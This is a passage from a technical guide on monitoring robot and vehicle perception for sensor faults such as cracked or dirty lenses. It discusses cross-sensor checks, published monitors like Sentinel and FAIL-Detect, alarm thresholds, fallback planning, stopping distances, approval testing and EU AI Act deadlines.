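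In another simulated scene, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera didn't, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed about 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, but the lidar missed it too. Because the camera and lidar both showed an empty road, the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. The monitor therefore needed the third sensor when the other two made the same error. In ten repeats with different light and weather, the first alarm came 7.54 seconds before the collision on average, and there were no false alarms.

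### Successive frames

A robot with only one camera can compare each frame with the one before. An object shouldn't vanish while it is still in view, and its class shouldn't change. Antonante and colleagues cite a rule that if an object is labeled a cyclist with a score above 0.7, it must keep that label, with a score above 0.6, for the next five frames.

In gun detection, such a rule would catch a false detection that scores 0.8 in one frame and 0.3 in the next. But a scratch can cause a false detection that scores 0.9 in every frame, which passes the test more easily than a real gun that someone is waving.

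The check becomes more useful if it takes the robot's own movement into account. For a simple camera, the distance in pixels between an object and the centre of the image is

x = f · X / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels, X is how far the object is to the side and Z is how far it is ahead. With f = 600, a person one metre to the side and six metres ahead appears 100 pixels from the centre. After the robot has driven two metres forward, the distance should be 150 pixels. A false person caused by a scratch would still be at about 100 pixels, so the monitor can tell that it is attached to the lens.

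This works only while the robot moves. It also misses cases where a scratch makes the detector mislabel a real object, because a phone labeled as a gun still moves through the image correctly. The monitor might catch that error if the label changes when the phone passes from a clear part of the image to the scratched part. If the robot and the person holding the phone both stay still, the label doesn't change.

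In the simulator, comparing successive frames added little to the comparison between sensors. The accuracy of the most probable explanation rose from 93.3% to 93.6%, while that of the smallest explanation fell from 91.1% to 89.3%.

### Several models on one image

A monitor can also run several detectors on the same image and measure how much their scores differ, usually by the variance. If three detectors give an object scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 for "gun", the variance is 0.087, which suggests that the detection is unreliable. If the scores are 0.93, 0.90 and 0.87, the variance is 0.0006 and the monitor raises no warning, even if the object is a phone and all three detectors are wrong.

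Antonante and colleagues point out that two classifiers trained on similar data may report the same wrong label, in which case comparing them can't reveal the error. This can happen because both can learn to rely on the same misleading cue, such as a hand pose. If no training picture shows a cracked lens, neither has learned to ignore a crack. Both also receive the same damaged pixels.

Suppose two detectors are each wrong on 10% of the images taken through a cracked lens. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of the images. If half of each detector's errors coincide with the other's, both are wrong on 5%, and comparing their outputs could miss five times as many errors as a builder who assumed independence would expect.

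Separate training runs help to some extent, since averaging ten networks improved calibration in tests by Ovadia and colleagues. Detectors trained on different images and built on different backbones should share fewer errors. The backbone may matter most, since it accounted for most of the differences in robustness that Pathak and colleagues measured. A builder can measure this overlap in errors directly by counting how often two detectors make the same mistake behind the same damaged cover.

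### Predicting what the robot should sense

A robot can also compare its readings with a prediction. The monitor by Isaku and colleagues uses a digital twin, a network that has learned the robot's normal behaviour, to forecast the next readings from recent ones. It raises an alarm when an error score for its forecasts is too high. A second output of the network reproduces the forecast, and a poor reproduction suggests that the forecast is unlike those in training. The monitor also repeats the forecast with random parts of the network switched off and measures how far the results differ.

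The tests used a simulated ferry disturbed by wind, waves and currents, and a simulated office robot whose position, orientation and speed readings were noisy for 80 seconds. The baseline was a simple monitor that measures only how far the forecast was from the actual readings.

| | Ferry, digital twin | Ferry, simple monitor | Robot, digital twin | Robot, simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.975 | 0.954 | 0.965 | 0.966 |
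| Normal periods flagged when the monitor catches 95% of the abnormal ones | 4.9% | 7.3% | 5.6% | 12.0% |

The paper reports a consistent advantage for the digital twin, but on the robot the two AUROC values are practically equal. The digital twin did raise fewer than half as many false alarms at the threshold that catches 95% of the abnormal periods. Repeating the forecasts did not help on the robot, because they never differed enough to count as uncertain, even though the monitor classed 51% of the periods as abnormal. Isaku and colleagues suspect that the forecasts were overconfident because the training data had too little variety. They considered tests on a real robot, but found it difficult and potentially unsafe to add noise to its sensors.

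*OOD-RL-Bench*, from July 2026, compares prediction with other checks under identical conditions. A learned program lands a simulated spacecraft in the game LunarLander, using eight numbers for position, speed, tilt, spin and leg contact. The benchmark uses 30 normal landings to set up eight monitors. It then tests them on nine faults, with 20 runs per fault, introducing the fault a third of the way through each run. The table gives averages over the nine faults for four of the monitors. A run lasts at most 334 steps after the fault begins, and a run with no alarm counts as the maximum delay.

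| Monitor | AUROC | Normal moments flagged when the monitor catches 95% of the abnormal ones | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the next state from the current state and action | 0.87 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics over a moving window of time | 0.84 | 38% | 49 |
| Disagreement among several predictive models | 0.72 | 64% | 132 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.65 | 74% | 109 |

The monitor with the best AUROC was also one of the slowest to raise an alarm. Its alarm threshold was its highest score on the normal data held out for calibration, and many abnormal scores fell below that. The window of statistics had almost as high an AUROC and raised the alarm more than five times as fast. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues also report that features from a series of observations worked better than standard OOD methods.

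The best AUROC for detecting noisy, missing or shuffled readings was at least 0.998, but for late readings it was only 0.70, because a late reading is a normal one that arrives at the wrong time. A frozen or delayed camera could be hard to detect for the same reason, which is a reason to keep the frame counters and time stamps described earlier.

The benchmark also shows that comparing a monitor's scores before and after a fault can overstate how well it detects the fault. One monitor's score rose towards the end of every run, even without a fault. Comparing moments before and after the fault gave this monitor an average AUROC of 0.90, but comparing faulty moments with the same moments in fault-free runs gave only 0.54. A tester who cracks a lens cover halfway through a drive could overestimate a monitor in the same way, because the light and the scene also change during the drive. The benchmark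 contains no camera images, so its ranking of monitors may not hold for a robot's vision.

### Checking the robot's plans

Robots that turn images directly into movement have no list of objects to compare. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, a monitor that compares the robot's successive plans instead. The robot's control program plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so successive plans overlap. If one plan goes left around an obstacle and the next goes right, the program may be about to fail.

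Because the program chooses its movements partly at random, Sentinel draws many possible plans at each step and compares their distributions:

total = Σ_i D(p_i, q_(i+1))

Here p_i describes the movements the program planned at step i for the overlapping period, q_(i+1) describes those it planned for the same period one step later, and D measures the difference between them. Sentinel raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold that 95% of successful runs stay below. For new runs under the same conditions, this limits the chance of a false alarm to about 5%.

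A program can also fail while planning consistently, for instance by putting an object in the wrong place. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is still making progress, based on a video of the robot, a description of the task and the time elapsed. In simulated tasks where most failures were of this kind, the consistency check caught only 44% of them. Together, the two checks caught 93%, but the false-alarm rate rose by seven percentage points.

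Agia and colleagues also tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushed a chair, in ten successful and ten failed runs:

| Check | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of plans | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Vision-language model | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Twenty runs are too few for a precise error rate, and the failures came from objects with unusual sizes or positions rather than from damaged cameras. A crack that creates a false obstacle in a fixed place might cause a steady detour, which would pass the consistency check. The vision-language model might detect that the robot is steering around empty space, unless it also detects the false obstacle.

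### A vision-language model as a second reader

The same kind of model could recheck a suspected weapon before the robot alerts anyone. It is usually trained on a much wider range of images than a detector for a few classes, so it may recognise a clarinet or a crisp packet that the detector has no class for. The robot can also ask the model what the person is holding, which is less suggestive than asking whether the object is a gun.

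In the tests described earlier, poor image quality made such models worse at judging which objects were present. None of those tests measured an error rate for suspected weapons, but their results suggest that a dirty lens would probably impair a second model too.

Sentinel's results suggest giving the model several frames. In one simulated task, GPT-4o judged every run a failure, including the successful ones, when it saw a single image. When it saw video, it correctly accepted 91% of the successful runs. Several frames should also help with a crack, as they would help a human reviewer. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to answer, which is slow when somebody may be holding a gun. However, it dates from 2024, and newer models may be faster and more accurate.

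A builder should test a second model on the detector's reports rather than on ordinary pictures, because the objects in false reports have already been misclassified once and are harder to identify. Suppose the second model mistakes 2% of ordinary phones for guns but confirms 40% of the detector's false gun reports. It would let through ten of 25 false reports, whereas a builder relying on the 2% figure would expect one at most. If the model can also cancel alerts, the builder needs to know how many real guns it dismisses. As with human reviewers, the test should include images from damaged lenses.

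### Whether to add sensors

The argument for more sensors is strongest for detecting obstacles. Camera, lidar and radar measure different things, so one of them often works when another doesn't, as the radar did with the deer. Three sensors can also identify a single fault where two can't. Even another camera can help. In *LIBERO-Plus*, a wrist camera roughly halved the performance drop from image faults for one robot model.

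One objection is that more sensors mean more faults. If each sensor has a 2% chance of developing a fault in a given week, a robot with three sensors develops at least one fault in 5.9% of weeks, and a robot with five in 9.6%. Working sensors can also disagree because they take readings at slightly different times or because one detects a glass door that another misses. Each disagreement may stop the robot. Extra sensors also cost money and need regular alignment.

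Tesla's chief executive raised a related objection, saying that radar had made the combined signal noisier. This can happen in a system that merges all its data into one estimate, and common methods of merging camera and lidar data lose much of their accuracy when one sensor fails. The objection is weaker against a separate comparison, because that leaves the camera's result unchanged and only reports the conflict.

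The benefit also shrinks when one event affects several sensors. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss a person 5% of the time. If the misses were independent, both would miss 0.25% of the time. If mud blinds both sensors 2% of the time, the joint rate is at least 2%, or at least eight times as high. Mounting the sensors apart, with separate covers and washers, reduces this overlap. For telling phones from guns, a second camera mounted elsewhere probably helps more than a lidar or radar. The builder can measure the benefit of a particular pair of sensors by splashing mud over the whole front of the robot, rather than one cover at a time, and counting how often both miss the same person.

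## Setting the alarm threshold and the robot's response

A monitor produces a score, and someone has to decide how high that score may go before the robot reacts and what the robot does then. A lower threshold causes more false alarms, so it makes sense to start from how many false alarms the operator can handle.

### Alarm budgets and persistence rules

Suppose one person supervises 20 patrol robots, needs three minutes to deal with each alarm and can spend 30 minutes of each eight-hour shift on false ones. That person can handle ten false alarms a shift, or an average of half an alarm per robot. Each robot processes ten frames a second, or 288,000 a shift, so the false alarm rate can be at most about 1.7 per million frames.

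A threshold that flags 5% of good frames gives 14,400 flags a shift. The usual remedy is a persistence rule, which raises an alarm only after several flagged frames in a row. If frames were independent, a rule of five in a row would give

288,000 × 0.05⁵ = 0.09 alarms per shift

or one false alarm in about 11 shifts, well within the budget.

But frames are not independent. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so if low sun or a blank wall makes the monitor flag one, it will probably flag the next as well. Let r be the chance that another flag follows a flagged frame. The 14,400 flags then form 14,400 × (1 − r) separate runs, and a share r⁴ of these runs reaches five frames:

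alarms per shift = 14,400 × (1 − r) × r⁴

| Chance that another flag follows (r) | Average length of a run | False alarms per shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (independent frames) | 1.05 frames | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2 frames | 450 |
| 0.8 | 5 frames | 1,180 |
| 0.9 | 10 frames | 945 |
| 0.99 | 100 frames | 138 |

The monitor flags 5% of the frames in every row. The number of alarms falls again at the bottom because the flags merge into fewer, longer runs, but it is still more than 200 times the budget. A builder can't work out r from the flag rate, so the safest way to set a persistence rule is to replay whole shifts recorded with clean sensors and count the alarms instead of the flags.

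The rule also delays correct alarms. If mud hits the lens and the monitor flags every frame from then on, the alarm comes after five frames, or half a second. If the monitor flags each frame with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, the average wait for five in a row is about one second, and at 50% it is about six seconds. A rule such as "four of the last five frames" shortens the wait but allows more false alarms.

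### High AUROC and frequent warnings

A recent test on a simulated robot arm shows that a detector can have a good AUROC without providing a usable alarm. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) monitored OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, on five tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The model made 100 attempts in each condition. It succeeded in 57 with unaltered images and in 17 with a black rectangle over part of the image.

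Their monitor applies logistic regression, a weighted sum turned into a probability, to the activity of one layer inside the model at each step. They trained it to recognise the last steps before a failure. In failed episodes with the black rectangle, the best version distinguished those steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. A comparison method, which measured how much the model's actions changed when the image changed slightly, scored 0.496, which is about chance.

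Mahato and Ren then applied the same monitor, without retraining, to camera jitter, which shifts the whole image. Its AUROC in failed jitter episodes was 0.689, so it kept some of its ability on a kind of image fault it was not trained on, but lost most of its advantage over chance. The earlier AUROC of 0.972 may also be too high, because the training and test episodes used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed.

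The alarm threshold was the 95th percentile of scores from episodes with unaltered images. A warning began after two consecutive steps above the threshold, lasted three steps and was followed by a five-step pause. The best version still averaged 3.32 warnings per episode with unaltered images.

Many of these warnings probably occurred because the steps above the threshold were clustered. Warnings were active in 2.63% of steps and each lasted three steps, which implies episodes of about 380 steps. If the 5% of steps above the threshold had been independent, the rule would have produced only about 0.9 warnings per episode. However, the robot stood still during each warning, which may have kept the score high and triggered another warning. Some warnings may also have been justified, because the model failed in 43 of the 100 episodes with unaltered images.

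The robot's response can also change how well the monitor works. With the black rectangle, the AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.815 when the robot stood still during warnings, because stopping changed the situations it encountered. Builders should therefore test the monitor with the response switched on.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. The builder collects n frames from a robot with good sensors, computes their scores and sorts them from lowest to highest. If α is the largest acceptable share of flagged good frames, the rule is

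threshold = the k-th lowest score, with k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The monitor flags a new frame if its score is above the threshold. For 999 calibration frames and a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, k = 1,000 × 0.999 = 999, so the threshold is the 999th-lowest calibration score, which is also the highest. A new good frame ranked with the calibration frames is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so it has a one in a thousand chance of ranking highest and being flagged. With only 998 calibration frames, k would still be 999 after rounding up, and there would be no 999th score to use as the threshold.

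At a rate of one in a thousand, the detector would still flag an average of 288 good frames a shift. To meet the budget of half an alarm without a persistence rule, the builder would need at least 575,999 calibration frames, about as many as the robot takes in two shifts. The one-in-a-thousand limit is also an average over possible calibration sets. By chance, about 5% of sets of 999 frames would give a threshold that flags more than three good frames in a thousand.

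The guarantee assumes that the calibration frames and the new frames are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability distribution. A set of 999 successive frames covers only 100 seconds, perhaps in a single corridor, and would not represent a whole shift. The calibration frames should therefore come from many places, days and times of day.

Sensor damage breaks the assumption that new frames come from the same distribution as the calibration frames. The score of a frame taken through a cracked lens is no longer equally likely to rank anywhere among the calibration scores, so the monitor might flag all such frames or none of them. If the threshold is 0.8, mud that raises scores to 0.95 sets off the alarm, but a thin haze that raises them to 0.7 does not.

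The guarantee limits only false alarms because the calculation uses only scores from good data. Even a monitor that outputs random numbers would satisfy it, flagging one frame in a thousand whether or not the sensor is damaged. To find out how often the monitor detects damage, the builder has to test it on damaged sensors, for example with the removable covers.

A harmless change can also break the assumption. If the robot moves to a brighter building, the false-alarm rate may rise far above the limit even though the lens is intact. Mahato and Ren note that changed conditions and dependence between successive steps can both break the assumption, so they describe their percentile threshold as a calibration rule rather than a safety guarantee.

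### FAIL-Detect

The dependence between frames matters less if the builder treats each whole run as one piece of data. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in FAIL-Detect, a two-stage monitor for robot arms that learn tasks by imitating people. Neither stage needs examples of failure.

In the first stage, a program turns the camera features and the robot's state, and in some versions its planned movements, into a single score at each step. The most consistent of the scores tested uses a normalizing flow trained on observations from successful demonstrations. This score is the squared distance from the centre of the flow's bell curve.

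The second stage sets a threshold that changes during the task, since a normal score may be higher while the robot grasps an object than while it moves through empty space:

threshold at time t = μ_t + h · s_t

The alarm threshold at time t is μ_t + h·s_t, where μ_t is the average score at that time in one group of successful runs and s_t describes how far normal scores stray from that average. For each run in a second group, the program finds the largest excess over μ_t, measured in units of s_t. It then sets h so that 95% of these largest values are at or below h. With h = 1.5, the threshold would be 16 when μ_t is 10 and s_t is 4, and 32 when they are 20 and 8. If conditions don't change, about 5% of successful runs should set off an alarm at some point during the run.

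Xu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks and two real ones. In some simulated runs, they raised the camera by 10 cm partway through, as if something had bumped it. This lowered the success rate of one type of control program from 85% to 63% on a task in which two robot arms pass a hammer to each other.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left alone, and random guessing would score 50%. The reported balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages use whichever score did best in each setting, so a builder who has to choose one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

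The real robot folded a towel or wiped up a spill. When Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and added an unfamiliar spatula, or used a green towel instead of a white or grey one, the monitor, using thresholds set on normal runs, often marked most runs as failures, including successful ones. This can happen when the exchangeability assumption is broken, although Xu and colleagues note that many of the successful runs were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. The simulated camera bump did not cause the same problem.

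Thresholds set on successful runs under the new conditions generally worked better. This method suits a planned change, such as a new kind of towel, but a robot whose lens has just cracked has no successful runs with that crack from which to set a threshold.

Xu and colleagues also found that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether its gripper was open, than on the images. Such a monitor might not react to a dirty lens until the robot had dropped something. The best-performing score was also fast enough to keep up with ten frames a second, taking about 0.04 seconds per step. The consistency check from Sentinel was too slow for that, taking 1.45 seconds because it drew 256 plans each time.

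### Limiting misses

To limit misses, the builder needs examples of faults. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, first decide how large an error in the robot's estimate of its position or heading is tolerable. They then record the monitor's score at the first moment in each run when the error exceeds that limit, and set the threshold low enough to catch nearly all of these faults. The guarantee is

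chance of a miss ≤ δ + 1/(m + 1) + D

where δ is a number that the builder chooses, m is the number of recorded faults, and D, between 0 and 1, measures how much the faults in service differ from the recorded ones. Even if D is 0, a limit of 5% takes at least 19 recorded faults, and a limit of one in a thousand takes at least 999.

Sinha and colleagues tested this in a flight simulator, where an aircraft taxied along a runway using a camera and a network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings. The weather could turn bad during the run. They used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. The miss rate stayed within the limit, and false alarms were close to zero even with the limit set at 5%. With a limit of 10%, more than 80% of the runs in which the aircraft stopped would otherwise have failed.

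That is a good result for 100 calibration runs, but the weather in the calibration and test runs came from the same distribution. If a builder calibrates on scratched covers and the lens later gets muddy, D could be close to 1 and the limit would be worthless. A builder can use this method for faults that are common and easy to reproduce, and a threshold based on good data for everything else.

### Choosing a response

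The right response depends on the cause of the alarm. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, note that adjusting a sensor's settings or switching to a backup can help with a sensor fault. Neither solves the problem when a familiar object appears in an unusual form, such as an overturned truck. For objects outside the detector's list of classes, they advise against a response that relies on better output from the detector.

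| Response | When it helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean or recalibrate | Dirt, mist or a camera that has shifted | Washing cannot repair a crack, and recalibrating on bad images can make the error worse |
| Ignore one sensor | Another working sensor covers the same area | The monitor may blame the wrong sensor |
| Slow down | The detector still finds objects, but only at short range | A robot that cannot see can still hit somebody |
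| Stop | The robot is in a safe place to stand | It may block an exit or stand in the way of traffic |
| Withhold the alert | A suspected weapon appears only in a flagged image | A real gun goes unreported |
| Ask a person | There is time to wait for an answer | The person sees the same damaged image |

Some responses disrupt work more than others, so each can have its own threshold and its own limit on false alarms. An operator might accept ten unnecessary lens washes a shift but only one unnecessary stop a month. The robot can start with the least disruptive response, washing the lens, and then check the score again. If the score stays high, the robot slows down and calls a technician. If the score falls, that suggests the cause was dirt rather than a crack.

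Withholding an alert needs the most care. Suppose 90% of a robot's false gun reports and 20% of its correct ones come from flagged images. Withholding all of these reports would prevent most false alerts but also one in five correct ones. A better rule might be to block only automatic actions, such as locking doors or calling the police, and send the report to a reviewer with a warning that the lens may be damaged. If the reviewer cancels the report, everyone who received it has to see the cancellation, as the cancelled alert at Kenwood showed.

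The builder also has to decide how an alarm ends. If the robot resumes work as soon as the score drops below the threshold, it may stop and start repeatedly while the score stays near that value. Requiring the score to fall below a second, lower threshold, or to stay low for a minimum time, prevents this. The method by Sinha and colleagues does not let the robot return to normal operation by itself after an alarm. This is cautious, but it means somebody has to restart the robot after every false alarm.

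### Fallbacks that are safe to reach

A fallback can fail if the robot starts planning it only after the alarm. A drone that loses its vision above a busy road can't simply land there, and without vision it may be unable to find another place to land. Sinha and colleagues therefore have the drone plan its fallback while its perception still works.

They begin with a recovery set, a set of situations in which the robot can stay safe without the sensor that failed. In symbols, R is a recovery set if

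f(x, π(g(x)), w) is in R for every x in R and every disturbance w

Here x is the robot's state, such as its position and speed, and g(x) is the part the robot can still measure. The recovery policy π chooses an action from those measurements alone, and f gives the next state. For a delivery drone, R could contain all the states in which it has landed on open ground, but not those in which it has landed on a road. If π keeps the motors off, a landed drone stays landed in any wind w that the builder has allowed for.

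During normal flight, the drone's controller makes two plans at every step. One continues the task. The other is a fallback plan that leads to the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, using only measurements that would still be available if vision failed. Both plans must begin with the same action, and the fallback plan must work for every position error and gust of wind within the assumed limits. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the drone follows the fallback plan it already has.

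The requirement changes how the drone flies even when nothing is wrong. In one simulation, it had to cross a road with safe ground on both sides. It kept a landing place available on the near side, slowed down, and crossed only once it had a plan that would reach the far side without vision. A drone that flew normally, and looked for a landing place only after its vision failed, came down on the road.

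In another simulation, the drone's vision failed while it was descending to land. The safe response was to climb and fly away, and the drone crashed when its controller had no fallback plan. The taxiing aircraft could just brake, because stopping was safe on the simulated runway. Stopping might not be safe on a real runway if another aircraft were about to land.

Both drone simulations used a perfect monitor, so they tested only the planning. The safety guarantee also requires the remaining measurements to be accurate, especially the drone's speed and tilt. A knock that cracks the lens could also damage the sensors that measure them.

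Stopping can also be dangerous for robots on the ground. When its camera fails, a patrol robot may be standing in a fire exit, a lift door or a forklift lane, and a robot arm may be holding something heavy above a person. A car that stops in a fast lane in fog may be hit from behind. The builder of a patrol robot can mark waiting areas on its map and require that it can always reach one using its wheel sensors and a laser scanner. On the way, the robot can use a simple safety check that Ferreira and colleagues give as an example, which compares the braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle the laser detects.

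If the wheel sensors drift by 3% of the distance travelled, a robot that drives ten metres to a marked waiting area could be 30 cm off when it arrives. The area needs at least that much free space on each side and must be close enough for the robot to reach before its position becomes too uncertain.

### Time and distance before the robot stops

A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late. In its July 2026 letter about Full Self-Driving, NHTSA asked Tesla how long each part of a warning takes, including the time from when an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement, when the driver takes over. NHTSA also asked whether the car slows, brakes or steers by itself at or before disengagement.

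The letter contains no values for these intervals, so all the inputs in the following example are assumptions. The car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and brakes at 6 m/s², and the driver starts braking at disengagement. The patrol robot moves at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s². For the robot, "disengagement" means that its normal control program hands over to the fallback. The total distance is

distance = v · (t₁ + t₂ + t₃) + v² / (2a)

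where v is the speed, a is the braking deceleration and the three times are the intervals before braking.

| Stage | Car, time | Car, distance | Robot, time | Robot, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset to recognition | 2.0 s | 60 m | 0.5 s | 0.75 m |
| Recognition to alert | 0.5 s | 15 m | 0.1 s | 0.15 m |
| Alert to disengagement | 4.0 s | 120 m | 0.2 s | 0.30 m |
| Braking to a stop | 5.0 s | 75 m | 1.5 s | 1.13 m |
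| Total | 11.5 s | 270 m | 2.3 s | 2.33 m |

If a vehicle is stopped 150 metres beyond the point where glare blinds the cameras, the car hits it at full speed 2.5 seconds after the alert, before the driver has taken over. With the same delays, the car could stop in time only if it were travelling at about 67 km/h or less. Recognising the glare in 0.5 seconds would save 45 metres. Also slowing at 2 m/s² from the moment of the alert would save about another 51 metres, which is one reason to ask what the car does before disengagement.

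The robot needs much less room to stop, but sometimes still too much. If its lens fails when a person is standing two metres ahead, it needs 2.33 metres to stop. To stop within two metres, it would have to be travelling at about 1.35 m/s or less when the lens failed. If the person is walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the two together cover about 5.8 metres before the robot stops.

Asking a person for help takes much longer than any step the robot can take on its own. If the robot kept driving for ten seconds while it waited for an operator's answer, it would travel another 15 metres. It should slow down or stop before it asks, if it is safe to do so there.

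This budget also includes the delay from the persistence rule. At ten frames a second, the car travels three metres and the robot 15 centimetres for each extra frame that the monitor waits. The robot's half-second recognition time applies if the monitor flags every frame after the lens fails. If it flags only half of them, the robot travels about nine metres during the six-second wait before it recognises the fault.

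## Deciding whether the robot is fit for service

Error rates, alarm rates and stopping distances differ between robots, so the person who approves a robot needs results from its own sensors, software and thresholds.

### The evidence to ask for

| Subject | Useful evidence | Weak substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Errors for each fault and severity, at the robot's own thresholds | One average over all faults |
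| False weapon reports | Number per operating hour, and the hours tested with each fault | Percentage of images |
| Monitor | Share of wrong reports caught, and share of correct reports withheld | AUROC alone |
| Warning time | Share of runs in which the warning came early enough to stop | Average that leaves out runs without a warning |
| Fallback | Where and how the robot ended up in each run | Number of times the fallback started |

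NHTSA's July 2026 letter to Tesla is a good model for an approver's questions. The agency asked for the system's maximum detection distance and maximum classification distance for an object in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. The two distances can differ widely. A patrol robot might notice that somebody is holding something from 15 metres away, but be able to tell a phone from a gun only from five metres away.

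If Tesla has no such figures, it must supply comparable test data or explain how and why it expects performance to differ from that in clear conditions. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system can't recognise at all, and a supplier that can't name any has probably not looked for them.

A score on a set of images can't replace an hourly error rate. The farm-machine monitor by Lee and colleagues flags an image as unsafe when its confidence falls below a "minimum performance threshold", but its published accuracy is a share of test images. To convert that share into errors per hour, an approver would need to know how often the machine encounters dirty or over-exposed views at work.

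### How many hours without a false report

A robot that runs for N hours without a false weapon report may still have an error rate above zero. If false reports occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in N hours is

e^(−λN)

The 95% upper limit is the rate λ at which the chance of seeing no false reports in N hours falls to 5%. Solving e^(−λN) = 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/N, or about 3/N. After 100 hours without a false report, the true rate could still be as high as three per 100 hours. Showing a rate below one per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without a false report. That is 300 days for one robot working ten hours a day, or about 19 days for 20 robots working eight hours a day.

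A good robot can easily fail this test. The patrol robot in the earlier example, with one false alert every 278 ten-hour days, is well within the limit but has only a 34% chance of completing 3,000 hours without one. A longer test that allows a few false reports gives it a better chance:

| False reports allowed | Hours needed to show fewer than one per 1,000 hours | Chance that this robot passes |
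|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 34% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 49% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 60% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 69% |

In every row, a robot that makes exactly one false report per 1,000 hours has a 5% chance of passing. The approver has to choose the row before the test starts, because extending the test after each false report would give a bad robot several chances to pass.

A similar limit applies to the monitor and the fallback. If the monitor catches all of n wrong reports, the 95% upper limit on the share it misses is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Showing that this share is below 5% therefore takes 59 catches out of 59. Sentinel caught ten failures out of ten on a real robot, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%. If 20 fallbacks all end safely, the failure rate could still be up to 14%. Wrong weapon reports are rare, so the tester will probably have to provoke them with damaged lens covers.

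### Hours with the fault in question

If the lens stays clean for all 3,000 hours, the test gives no upper bound on the error rate with a cracked lens. If the lens is cracked for 30 of those hours, the bound is 3/30 per hour, or one false report every ten hours.

Testing each fault for 3,000 hours would take years for a small fleet. The approver can accept a higher rate for a fault that seldom lasts long, because the overall rate is

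overall rate = Σ_i share_i × rate_i

Here share_i is the fraction of operating time the robot spends in condition i, and rate_i is the number of false reports per hour in that condition. Suppose each robot's lens cracks once a year and the approver allows cracks to add 0.1 false reports per 1,000 hours. If inspections always find cracks, a crack goes unnoticed for half the inspection interval on average.

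| Inspection | Share of time with a cracked lens | Highest acceptable rate while cracked | Test hours needed without a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 4.1% | One per 411 hours | 1,233 |
| Weekly | 0.96% | One per 96 hours | 288 |
| Daily | 0.14% | One per 14 hours | 41 |

Daily inspection therefore shortens the test of cracked lenses from 1,233 hours to 41. The operator needs repair records to estimate how often lenses crack, and the calculation fails if inspectors overlook the cracks. People near that robot may also find one false weapon report every 14 hours unacceptable, even if it has little effect on the average.

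### Why repeated footage does not count

Replaying a 30-hour recording 100 times still provides only 30 hours of evidence, because a detector normally gives the same output for the same images. Laying 100 different simulated cracks over the recording tests more cracks, but the people, objects and lighting still come from the same 30 hours. Ten robots in one corridor at the same time also see many of the same scenes, so ten hours of their combined work provide less evidence than ten separate hours.

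The supplier should exclude any hours it used to adjust the detector or its thresholds, since those adjustments may have removed exactly the errors that occurred in those hours.

Three thousand hours in an empty warehouse are weak evidence because there is little to mistake for a gun, so it helps to count the hand-held objects the robot encounters as well as the hours. If a robot encounters 20 such objects an hour in service, 3,000 hours correspond to 60,000 encounters. Actors can stage encounters much faster, but five actors with ten phones soon repeat the same poses.

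### What EU law requires

Neither of the two main EU laws on robots with learned detectors sets a maximum rate of false reports. Article 15 of the AI Act, quoted here from the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and keep it throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to faults in the system or its surroundings, and backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this.

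Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to state the system's accuracy, and the measures they used, in the instructions. Article 13 extends this duty to robustness and to foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy or robustness. An approver can therefore check whether the instructions cover a dirty lens, but neither article prescribes a test for one. Under Article 15, the Commission is also to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually make the meaning of "appropriate" more definite. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

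The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates for a robot are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as remote biometric identification |
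| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for the products listed in Annex I |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

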